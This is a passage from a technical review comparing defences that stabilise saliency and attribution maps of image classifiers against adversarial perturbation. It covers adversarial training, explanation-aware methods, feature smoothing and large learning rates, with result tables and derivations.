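| X-MART | 69.2 | 0.098 | 0.0 | 0.019 | 75.1–83.6 |
| RAR | 98.3 | 0.294 | 0.0 | 0.033 | 80.0–87.1 |
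| ATEX | 30.8 | 0.098 | 22.2 | 0.098 | 87.8 |
| CRC | 38.4 | 0.175 | 31.1 | 0.219 | 77.2 |

The ordinary methods almost completely stopped the targeted prediction-preserving attack, with fooling rates that Hahnemann and colleagues round to 0 per cent. The attacked maps were on average at least 0.185 from the square, more than twice the threshold of 0.084, so the result hardly depends on the exact threshold the human judges set.

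However, the attack didn't always preserve the prediction, because it pushed every image towards its correct label, including images that the model had misclassified. TRADES classified 79.8 per cent of clean images correctly but 97.7 per cent of attacked ones, so the attack corrected the prediction for at least 17.9 per cent of the images. Even if every fooled map belonged to an image that the model had originally classified correctly, the fooling rate among those images would be at most about 0.4 per cent.

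The ordinary methods lost between 12 and 17 percentage points of clean accuracy in providing this protection. Hahnemann and colleagues give a range of 5 to 22 points for all the defences, although the smallest losses in their detailed results are about 4 points. X-TRADES had one of these smallest losses when trained against the targeted prediction-preserving attack, with a clean accuracy of 88.1 per cent and a fooling rate of 0.2 per cent. It was the better choice for a defender concerned only with that attack.

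Ordinary adversarial training did better when the defence also had to protect the prediction. Under the targeted dual attack, the three ordinary methods classified 31 to 38 per cent of images correctly, compared with 26 to 30 per cent for the explanation-aware methods and at most 4 per cent for ATEX and CRC. But the ordinary models still misclassified most images while their maps barely changed, so a user would see a normal-looking map beside a wrong prediction. This is the goal of an explanation-preserving attack, and under that attack the ordinary models misclassified 62 to 69 per cent of images, with an average map change of less than 0.02.

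### Training for one attack and facing another

A defender rarely knows the attacker's goal, so Hahnemann and colleagues also tested each explanation-aware model against attacks it hadn't been trained on. The next table shows the fooling rates, in per cent, of the targeted prediction-preserving attack against models trained on different attacks.

| Attack used in training | X-PGD-AT | RAR | X-MART | X-TRADES |
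|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Explanation-preserving | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Prediction-preserving, square | 99.9 | 98.3 | 69.2 | 0.2 |
| Prediction-preserving, no target | 99.2 | 98.6 | 32.5 | 2.9 |
| Dual, square | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dual, no target | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When trained on a prediction-preserving attack, X-PGD-AT, RAR and X-MART failed against that same attack, but they resisted it after training on almost any attack that changes the prediction. This may be because these three methods compute the classification loss mainly on the attacked image. A prediction-preserving attack pushes that image towards its correct label, so the model trains on images that are unusually easy to classify. X-TRADES instead computes the classification loss on the clean image and penalises any difference between the clean and attacked predictions.

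The tuning search also weighted map stability differently, at 8 for X-TRADES (the highest value allowed), 4 for RAR and 1 for X-PGD-AT. Training RAR with X-TRADES's classification loss, and X-TRADES with RAR's weight settings, would show which difference mattered.

The X-TRADES results also show that a model can have stable attribution maps without robust predictions. Under a dual attack, a model trained with X-TRADES on the targeted prediction-preserving attack had a fooling rate of 0.1 per cent but classified only 3 per cent of the images correctly. Ivankay and colleagues had found the same with AAT, using Integrated Gradients.

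Robustness also carried over between target maps. Hahnemann and colleagues trained models against dual attacks that highlighted one half of the image, then attacked them with the opposite half as the target. Fooling rates never exceeded 1 per cent. However, the researchers did not report how often the same attacks fooled an undefended model, so the low rates could be partly due to targets that are hard to reach.

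### How fair was the comparison?

The experiments cover one dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, one small architecture and one explanation method. Hahnemann and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger datasets and models, but did not test this. Earlier comparisons suggest the opposite for Integrated Gradients. In those, RAR and AAT usually kept more of the top features in place than ordinary adversarial training did, though the attacks were weaker.

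The explanation-aware extensions also received less training than the ordinary methods. The ordinary methods ran for 10 epochs in batches of 128 images, which amounts to about 3,100 weight updates on the 40,000 training images. The extensions used batches of 1,000. The main text describes three epochs for each trial and three more for the best ones, while an appendix gives 10 epochs, so the extensions received between 240 and 400 updates. This may explain some of their failures.

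Tuning favoured the extensions instead. X-PGD-AT and RAR had 30 trials for each attack goal and X-TRADES and X-MART had 60, while the ordinary methods used settings from earlier papers. But the search covered only weights of 0.5 or more on the explanation terms. X-PGD-AT is identical to PGD-AT when that weight is zero and the attacks target only predictions, so a wide enough search with equal training should do at least as well as PGD-AT on whatever measure it optimises. When trained on prediction-only attacks, X-PGD-AT reached a clean accuracy of only 69.6 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for PGD-AT, which suggests that the search missed good settings.

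The ATEX and CRC models were trained for 200 epochs, so a lack of training can't explain their results, but unsuitable settings might. Noppel adds that published settings for ATEX were available only for LeNet, a much older and simpler architecture. CRC's fooling rate under the targeted prediction-preserving attack also varied too much across the three models to rank it reliably against ATEX, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points.

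ATEX reduced the fooling rate from 99.8 to 30.8 per cent while keeping a clean accuracy of 87.8 per cent, a different trade-off from that of the ordinary methods. Ordinary adversarial training with smaller perturbations might achieve a lower fooling rate at the same accuracy, but Hahnemann and colleagues trained only with perturbations of 8/255. Plotting fooling rate against clean accuracy for several perturbation sizes would show whether it does.

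### Why might ordinary adversarial training protect the map?

Hahnemann and colleagues leave the reason open. One candidate is that GradCAM and the prediction depend on the same activations. ResNet20 averages its last activation grids over all positions and applies a single linear layer. When GradCAM explains the logit $z_c$ of class $c$, its value $m_i$ at grid position $i$ therefore satisfies

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_i m_i ,$$

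where $b_c$ is a constant and the map has not yet been enlarged or rescaled. An attack that leaves the logit unchanged can't alter the map's total, but it can rearrange the map. For example, a two-cell map could change from (3, 1) to (1, 3) with no effect on the logit. Robust predictions alone are therefore not enough. Adversarial training would also have to steady the individual activations, which researchers could check by measuring how far each one moves under attack. If this is the cause, the benefit should be weaker for explanation methods that don't use these activations.

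Adversarial training may instead make the whole network less sensitive. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, it greatly reduced both the gradient norm and the Hessian norm. If the lower layers were less sensitive, the activations, and so the GradCAM map, would change less. One could test this by training models with a gradient penalty and no adversarial images, matching the sensitivity and clean accuracy of the adversarially trained models. If their maps resisted attacks equally well, low sensitivity would be the likely cause.

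The attack may also have missed damaging perturbations that exist. Hahnemann and colleagues chose 500 steps after studying how quickly the attack converged, but they studied undefended models, as the near-zero accuracies show. Attacks on defended models may need more steps. Running more steps from several random starting points, and trying perturbed images made for other models, would give a better estimate of the worst case.

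The extensions may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to explanations, such as too few updates or poorly chosen weights. Giving every method the same number of updates and adding a small explanation penalty to a finished PGD-AT model would test this. If the penalty still didn't help, the case for ordinary adversarial training would be much stronger.

### Sparser gradient maps

Researchers had noticed years earlier that adversarial training changes explanations. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) found that it made Integrated Gradients maps much sparser, meaning that fewer pixels carried most of the score. The effect was stronger with DeepSHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values for deep networks, but those examples covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Work from 2019 found that the gradient maps of adversarially trained models followed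 the outlines of objects more closely.

A short calculation suggests why. If the perturbation is small, the loss is nearly linear, and the worst attack moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

Adversarial training therefore acts like a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its components. Penalising it favours sparse gradients. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have about the same Euclidean length, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.42. RAR's IG-NORM objective penalises roughly the same norm when perturbations are small.

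Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study a close variant of adversarial training with weight decay, and let the numbers of images and neurons grow while the perturbation shrinks. Training then selects a classifier that, among those with the lowest possible expected loss, minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of the network's complexity. The theorem does not cover deep networks or the original form of adversarial training.

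Their experiments suggest that the effect extends to ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, where larger training perturbations gave sparser gradients with lower L1 norms. Even small perturbations made gradients sparser, with accuracy comparable to ordinary training. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's total length increased sparsity, as one would expect if the limit on each pixel is responsible.

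The loss of accuracy also depends on the form of adversarial training. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) replaced the fixed limit on perturbations with a penalty on their size. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its methods produced sparser attribution maps with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

However, a sparse attribution map can still be unstable. A map with its whole score on one pixel is as sparse as possible, even if a tiny perturbation moves that score to another pixel.

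### Stability relative to the output

Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity and stability separately on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block, averaging their measures over 1,000 test images that all three models classified correctly.

They measured sparsity with the Gini index. Sort the absolute scores of a map with $d$ features from smallest to largest, and write $h_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th. Then

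$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{h_{(k)}}{\|h\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d} .$$

The index is 0 if all scores are equal and $1 - 1/d$ if one feature has the whole score.

For stability under random noise, they computed the structural similarity between clean and noisy maps. Adversarial training improved it on all three datasets, and smoothing improved it further. Their other measure, relative output stability or ROS, compares the change in the map with the change in the logits $z$:

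$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\big(h(x)-h(x')\big)/h(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)} .$$

The division in the numerator is feature by feature, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A high ROS means the map changes a lot while the output changes little. In the table, "Ord.", "Adv." and "Smooth" stand for the three kinds of training.

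| Dataset and map | Gini: Ord. | Gini: Adv. | Gini: Smooth | ROS: Ord. | ROS: Adv. | ROS: Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
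| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but raised ROS in all six comparisons. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that it makes explanations less stable relative to the output.

Adversarial training could raise ROS without making the maps less stable. It is meant to keep the logits steady, which shrinks the denominator. If the logits change half as much and the map's relative change stays the same, ROS doubles. Sparse maps can also inflate the numerator because they contain many scores near zero. A score that rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a change of 1, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 counts as 0.2. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show whether the maps became less stable.

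### Feature-map smoothing

To lower ROS, Bhusal and colleagues added a block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. If $A$ is the stack of activation grids at that point, the block outputs

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}_\sigma(A)\big).$$

The Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}_\sigma$ replaces each activation with a weighted average over a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The convolution then mixes the grids at each position, using learned weights. The block is meant to suppress sharp local fluctuations that make the input gradient unstable. Because it adds the smoothed grids to the original ones, fine detail can still pass through. Training is ordinary adversarial training, with no explanation term.

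In the main results, smoothing lowered ROS in every comparison with plain adversarial training, but never below the level of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 gradient maps, it lowered ROS by only 0.01, and placing the smoothing block later in the network gave a slightly higher ROS than leaving it out.

A test of other filters casts doubt on the size of these improvements. Under Bhusal and colleagues' formula for $\sigma$, the Gaussian filter is so wide that, within a 3-by-3 window, its corner weights are at least 95 per cent of the central one. This makes it almost the same as a plain average, which they tested separately as a "mean filter". Yet with Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, ROS was 8.56 with the Gaussian filter and 10.18 with the mean filter, compared with 9.19 without smoothing. In five of the six comparisons, the difference between these nearly identical filters was larger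 than the improvement credited to smoothing. Repeated training runs would show how much of the improvement is chance.

Smoothing had little effect on accuracy except on ImageNette. The test attack targeted predictions.

| Training | Fashion-MNIST: clean (%) | Fashion-MNIST: attacked (%) | CIFAR-10: clean (%) | CIFAR-10: attacked (%) | ImageNette: clean (%) | ImageNette: attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
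| Ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 90.9 | 4.8 | 96.3 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 54.3 | 70.8 | 12.2 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3 | 66.8 | 80.8 | 53.9 | 66.6 | 13.5 |

They also checked faithfulness by removing the highest-scored pixels and measuring how much the model's output fell. Adversarial training gave scores similar to or better than those from ordinary training, and smoothing mostly preserved them. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, for instance, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 with either form of adversarial training. But they did not run an attack designed to change the maps, so the results don't show whether smoothing protects explanations from an adversary.

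People preferred the smoothed maps. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced each map. When they rated whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision, the averages were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. For trust in the classification, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. In a side-by-side comparison, 58 per cent chose the smoothed map as the easiest to understand, 27 per cent chose the adversarial one and 15 per cent chose the ordinary one.

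Most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training. Smoothing added only 0.06 points, which was highly statistically significant but small relative to the standard deviation of about 1. Higher trust is useful only if the model is reliable. A study that included wrong predictions could test whether these clearer maps help people notice mistakes or make them more likely to accept them.

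## Robustness from large learning rates

The defences described so far add a penalty, perturbed images or a smoother activation function to ordinary training. Mehrpanah and colleagues change only the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small random batches of training data, produces robust gradient maps without these additions if the learning rate is large enough. This would be implicit regularisation, a bias towards certain solutions that comes from the optimiser's settings rather than an added penalty.

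### Sharpness and the edge of stability

The argument starts with a network's sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of its training loss with respect to the weights. Sharpness describes how the loss curves as the weights change, whereas the input Hessian describes curvature as the image changes.

A loss with a single weight, $L(\theta) = \frac12\lambda\theta^2$, shows why the learning rate $\eta$ limits sharpness. Its gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so each update gives

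$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta .$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Training therefore diverges above a sharpness of 400 at a learning rate of 0.005, and above 4 at a learning rate of 0.5.

Neural networks follow this rule loosely. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), which used the whole training set for each update, sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and hovered there. Meanwhile, the loss fluctuated but fell over longer periods. The overshooting itself reduces the sharpness, which keeps training from diverging. According to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026), the loss's third derivatives push the weights towards flatter regions once the oscillations are large enough.

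With small batches, sharpness settles below $2/\eta$, and smaller batches give lower values. Liao and colleagues attribute this to batch noise, which enlarges the oscillations and so strengthens the push towards flatter regions. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient does settle at $2/\eta$ under SGD.

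### From the weights to the input

Proposition 1 of Mehrpanah and colleagues combines two inequalities. The first is from Wu and Su's *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), which assumes squared loss, zero training error and one training example per update. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the output for example $i$ with respect to the weights. Near a minimum, an update on example $i$ with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error along $g_i$ by $1 - \eta\|g_i\|^2$. Wu and Su prove that SGD can be stable there only if the average of $\|g_i\|^2$ is at most $2/\eta$. This average equals the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, so the condition is stricter than the one for full-batch training, which limits only the largest eigenvalue.

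The second inequality extends an idea from Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. The first layer multiplies its weights $W$ by the input $x$, so sensitivity to one is related to sensitivity to the other. If $\delta$ is the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to the product $Wx$, then the gradient with respect to $W$ has length $\|\delta\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to $x$ has length at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|$. Therefore

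$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{\|W\|^2}\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_W f\|^2 .$$

The same reasoning works for every later layer $l$, with weights $\theta_l$ and the previous layer's activations $h_{l-1}$ as its input. Adding up the layers gives

$$c(x)\,\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_\theta f\|^2, \qquad c(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\|h_{l-1}\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}\|^2} .$$

This derivation is for fully connected layers. A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, so its weight gradient is a sum of contributions from different positions, which can partly cancel.

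Together, the two inequalities limit the input curvature to roughly $2/(c\,\eta)$. Under Proposition 1, a larger learning rate does not increase the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian on average. This result holds if training with a constant learning rate has nearly converged to a stable solution, the loss is twice differentiable, and $c$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

The assumption about $c$ carries the most weight. Consider the tiny network $f(x) = w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, trained on the single example $x = 1$ with target 1. Two solutions fit it perfectly:

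| | $w_1 = 1,\; w_2 = 1$ | $w_1 = 10,\; w_2 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output for positive $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Input gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the weight Hessian's eigenvalues | 2 | 100 |
| $c$ | 2 | 100 |
| Largest stable learning rate | 1 | 0.02 |

With a learning rate of 0.005, SGD can settle at either solution, but with 0.5 only the first is stable. So the larger learning rate can cut the curvature in the weights to a fiftieth without changing the function or its gradient map. In that case $c$ falls by the same factor, which the third assumption rules out. That assumption is also nearly the same as the conclusion, because $c$ rises when the hidden layers become less sensitive to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that $c$ rose with the learning rate in a three-layer network trained on MNIST, but they did not check this on the larger networks in their main experiments.

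Even with all three assumptions, the proof shows only that the upper limit on the curvature falls. If $c = 1$ at both learning rates, the limit falls from 400 to 4, but the actual curvature could still rise from 3 to 3.5. According to the proof, the gap between the limit and the actual curvature shrinks as the learning rate grows. This weakens the case for the conclusion, because when the gap shrinks, the curvature falls by less than the limit does, or doesn't fall at all.

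The bound also does not directly measure how fragile the maps are. For squared loss, the proof limits an eigenvalue equal to the squared length of the input gradient, which is non-zero even for a linear model, whose gradient is constant. The theory therefore predicts shorter gradients, whereas the experiments measure how much gradients change direction.

The experiments also depart from the theory's conditions. The learning rate decays, training stops at a chosen loss, and the training data include blended images with blended labels, which generally prevent the loss from reaching zero. But the small MNIST network had steadier maps at higher learning rates well before it converged, so the effect may hold more broadly than the proposition states. The evidence for large learning rates comes mainly from these measurements.

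### The comparison on ImageNette

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from scratch on ImageNette. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They stopped training at a set training loss so that the models they compared would fit the data about equally well.

Their sensitivity measure scales the clean and attacked maps to unit length and takes the distance between them. If the maps differ by an angle $\alpha$, this distance is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, which ranges from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. The attack tries to maximise this distance, with a small penalty for changing the model's log-probabilities.

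One of the competing methods is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat regions of the training loss directly:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \delta) .$$

Each training step first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. The method resembles adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the image.

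The table shows accuracy and the average sensitivity of gradient maps on 500 images. ResNet-50 used softplus and the transformer used GELU, both of which are smooth activation functions.

| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy (%) | ResNet-50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, small learning rate | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation before training | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 |
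| Smooth activation after training | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 |
| Explicit penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 | 0.30 | 66 | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |

On ResNet-50, raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 cut the sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, equivalent to a fall from 36 to 6 degrees, and raised accuracy by six percentage points. Swapping ReLU for softplus after training gave even steadier maps but reduced accuracy to 10 per cent, the level of random guessing among ten classes. The explicit penalty did about as well as the large learning rate on both measures, so the large learning rate's main advantage is that it adds no computation to each update.

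Some maps were much less stable than the average. With the large learning rate, the standard deviation across images was 0.24, more than twice the mean. A model would produce similar figures if, for example, its maps turned by about 40 degrees for 15 per cent of images and not at all for the rest.

The transformer had little room to improve, since its baseline sensitivity was already 0.11. That baseline was also unusual because Mehrpanah and colleagues had replaced vision transformers' usual GELU with ReLU. When they restored GELU before training, the small learning rate gave a sensitivity of 0.07. This matched the ReLU model trained at the large learning rate, but the GELU model was less accurate. A single large learning rate made the transformer's training unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classifier.

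The ResNet-50 baseline looks weak too, reaching 77 per cent compared with 96.3 per cent for Bhusal and colleagues' ordinarily trained model on the same dataset. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose a low learning rate for the baseline because several competing methods diverged at higher ones. Someone who already trains with a well-chosen learning rate may therefore gain much less. The largest learning rates at which ResNet-50 still trained gave less stable maps than somewhat lower ones.

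The results for sharpness-aware minimisation raise doubts about the proposed cause. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes this method as a direct penalty on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, closely connected to the effect of large learning rates. If flatness in the weights were enough, sharpness-aware minimisation and large learning rates should have produced similar maps. But sharpness-aware minimisation reached only 0.30 on ResNet-50, and on CIFAR-10 it made a ResNet-18's maps less stable than the baseline's (0.45 compared with 0.35). It may have reduced sharpness less than large learning rates did. Measuring every trained model's sharpness would show whether attribution sensitivity follows it. Varying the batch size would also test this, because smaller batches lower sharpness too.

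### How far the result reaches

The attack was weak. It took ten steps of size 0.01 and could change the image by a Euclidean length of at most 1, measured after pixel values were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an ImageNette image, that is less than a fifth of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale. If the step size was also a Euclidean length, the ten steps covered at most a tenth of the permitted distance.

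Random perturbations give another reason for caution. They changed the gradient maps of the ResNet-50 trained with the large learning rate by 0.15 on average, more than the 0.10 from the attack. Random noise can't do more damage than the worst perturbation of the same size, so either the noise was larger than the attack or the search missed more damaging perturbations. The large learning rate also had a smaller advantage in the random test, where the change was 0.23 for the baseline and also 0.15 for sharpness-aware minimisation.

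Results on smaller datasets were mixed. On STL10, which has few labelled images, the large learning rate reduced the sensitivity of a ResNet-34's gradient maps from 0.27 to 0.16. For a small vision transformer, it reduced sensitivity only from 0.69 to 0.65, and it made the GradCAM maps more sensitive, from 0.38 to 0.53. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers don't converge reliably with so little data. They also expect smaller gains when a model does much worse on test images than on training images.

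The experiments cover only models trained from scratch, and pretrained transformers and the full ImageNet dataset are left to future work. Many users start from a pretrained model, and it is unknown whether a short fine-tuning run with a large learning rate would make its attribution maps more stable. Proposition 1 also excludes adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight and are common in transformer training. Attention-based maps mostly do not benefit from large learning rates, for reasons unrelated to input curvature.

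The comparison is also limited because it omits the specialised methods RAR, CRC, ATEX and R2ET, as well as the Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues. Its explicit penalty is called "explicit curvature regularization", but it penalises the length of the input gradient, much like the method of Ross and Doshi-Velez.

### Two rankings from 2026

Hahnemann and colleagues found ordinary adversarial training better than specialised defences in most comparisons, while Mehrpanah and colleagues ranked it behind a large learning rate. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

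| | Hahnemann and colleagues | Mehrpanah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
| Main explanation method | GradCAM | Input gradient |
| Attack on the maps | 500 steps, retuned for each model | 10 steps, same settings throughout |
| Largest change to the image | 8/255 per pixel value | Total length of 1 after rescaling |
| Measure | Mean squared error, fooling rate | Angle between maps |
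| Perturbation in adversarial training | 8/255, seven steps | 0.0001 for ResNet-50, one step |
| Starting point | Already trained models | Random weights |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably the strength of adversarial training. The perturbations that Mehrpanah and colleagues used for ResNet-50 were at least 300 times smaller than those of Hahnemann and colleagues. Mehrpanah and colleagues had favoured settings with high accuracy, which explains why adversarial training didn't reduce accuracy in their tests but reduced it by 12 to 17 percentage points in the other study. Surprisingly, such tiny perturbations still cut the sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.21. The significance tests compare images, not repeated training runs, so they can't show how much of that drop is due to chance.

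The data matter as well. When Mehrpanah and colleagues used CIFAR-10, adversarial training did better than or about as well as the large learning rate:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Large learning rate | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

On ImageNette, by contrast, the large learning rate reduced the sensitivity of ResNet-50's GradCAM maps from 0.22 to 0.05, while adversarial training reduced it to 0.15. The choice of explanation method alone therefore can't account for the different rankings.

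The order could also depend on which measure is used, since mean squared error, unlike the angle, depends on the size of the scores. A model can have a fooling rate of zero even if its maps change noticeably, as long as they stay far enough from the attacker's target.

The rankings don't contradict each other, because adversarial training is the only defence they share, but they can't be combined into a single order with large learning rates at the top. Hahnemann and colleagues tested adversarial training against strong attacks, and nobody has tested a large learning rate that way. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack either. In earlier CIFAR-100 experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, a low-curvature network was barely better than a standard one at classifying attacked images, so a large learning rate may offer little protection against a dual attack.

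A direct comparison would involve training the same CIFAR-10 network at several learning rates, with and without adversarial training at several perturbation sizes, and running the 500-step attacks on every model. Measuring both gradient and GradCAM maps by angle and by mean squared error would then separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the test.

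## Whether robustness carries over to other explanation methods

Researchers designed most of these defences for input gradients or Integrated Gradients. People also use GradCAM, LRP, attention maps, LIME and SHAP, so a defence is general only if it stabilises their explanations too.

The table compares each kind of training with ordinary training. "A" stands for a search for harmful input changes, "N" for random noise and "R" for retraining the model on new data. A dash means none of the studies compared here tested the combination.

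| Training | Input gradient | Integrated Gradients | GradCAM | LRP or DeepLIFT | Attention maps | LIME, SHAP and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | better (N) | – | – | – | – | mostly better (N, R) |
| Smooth activation | mostly better (A, N) | mostly better (A) | mostly better (A) | mostly better (A) | mixed (A) | better (R) |
| Gradient penalty | mixed (A) | mixed (A) | mixed (A) | mixed (A) | mixed (A) | – |
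| Hessian penalties, including SSR | mostly better (A, N) | better (A, N) | – | better (N) | – | – |
| Explanation-aware adversarial training | better (A) | better (A) | depends on the training attack (A) | – | – | – |
| ATEX and CRC | mostly better (A, N) | – | partly better (A) | – | – | – |
| R2ET | mixed (A) | – | – | – | – | – |
| ExpO | unclear (N) | – | – | – | – | LIME better (N) |
| Ordinary adversarial training | mostly better (A, N) | mostly better (A, N) | better (A) | mostly better (A, N) | mixed (A) | – |
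| Large learning rate | better (A) | mixed (A) | mostly better (A) | mixed (A) | mixed (A) | – |

The LRP result for Hessian penalties comes from a network that also used weight decay and softplus, so the penalty may not be the only cause. The explanation-aware models in the GradCAM column were trained on GradCAM maps, so their results don't show that robustness carries over from another method. The last column has no "A" because these studies tested LIME and SHAP only under random noise or retraining, not against a search for the worst perturbation.

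### Gradient and propagation methods

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the sensitivity of six explanation methods on the same models: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradCAM, DeepLIFT, the gradient multiplied by the input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Each cell in the table below gives the sensitivity with a small learning rate, then with a large one.

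| Network and data | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated Gradients | GradCAM | DeepLIFT | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNette | 0.61 → 0.10 | 0.12 → 0.04 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.01 |
| ResNet-34, STL10 | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.07 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.05 → 0.12 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 → 0.24 | 0.35 → 0.23 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.13 | 0.16 → 0.05 |

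The large learning rate improved 15 of the 18 results, so the benefit usually carried over within this group. Failures also carried over. On CIFAR-10, the explicit gradient penalty raised sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.57 for gradient maps and from 0.27 to 0.55 for GradCAM maps.

The exceptions for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on CIFAR-10 are small in absolute terms, and repeated training runs would show whether they are due to chance. A real effect is plausible for Integrated Gradients, since low curvature near the image isn't enough to stabilise its maps.

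The low figures for some methods don't represent the worst case. In the ResNet-50 with the small learning rate, random noise changed Integrated Gradients maps by 0.20, twice as much as the attack did. Wang and colleagues left guided backpropagation out of their study because its maps may hardly depend on the model, in which case the maps' stability means little.

An attacker may be able to compute a perturbation that distorts the gradient map and reuse it against Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Attacking those two methods directly takes far more computation because they average many gradients.

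Wang and colleagues argue that a single perturbation is less likely to distort both an image's gradient map and its Integrated Gradients map when the model is smooth. A perturbation can distort both maps by moving the image across a ridge in the model's output, and a smoother model has fewer ridges. They report that their experiments confirmed the effect.

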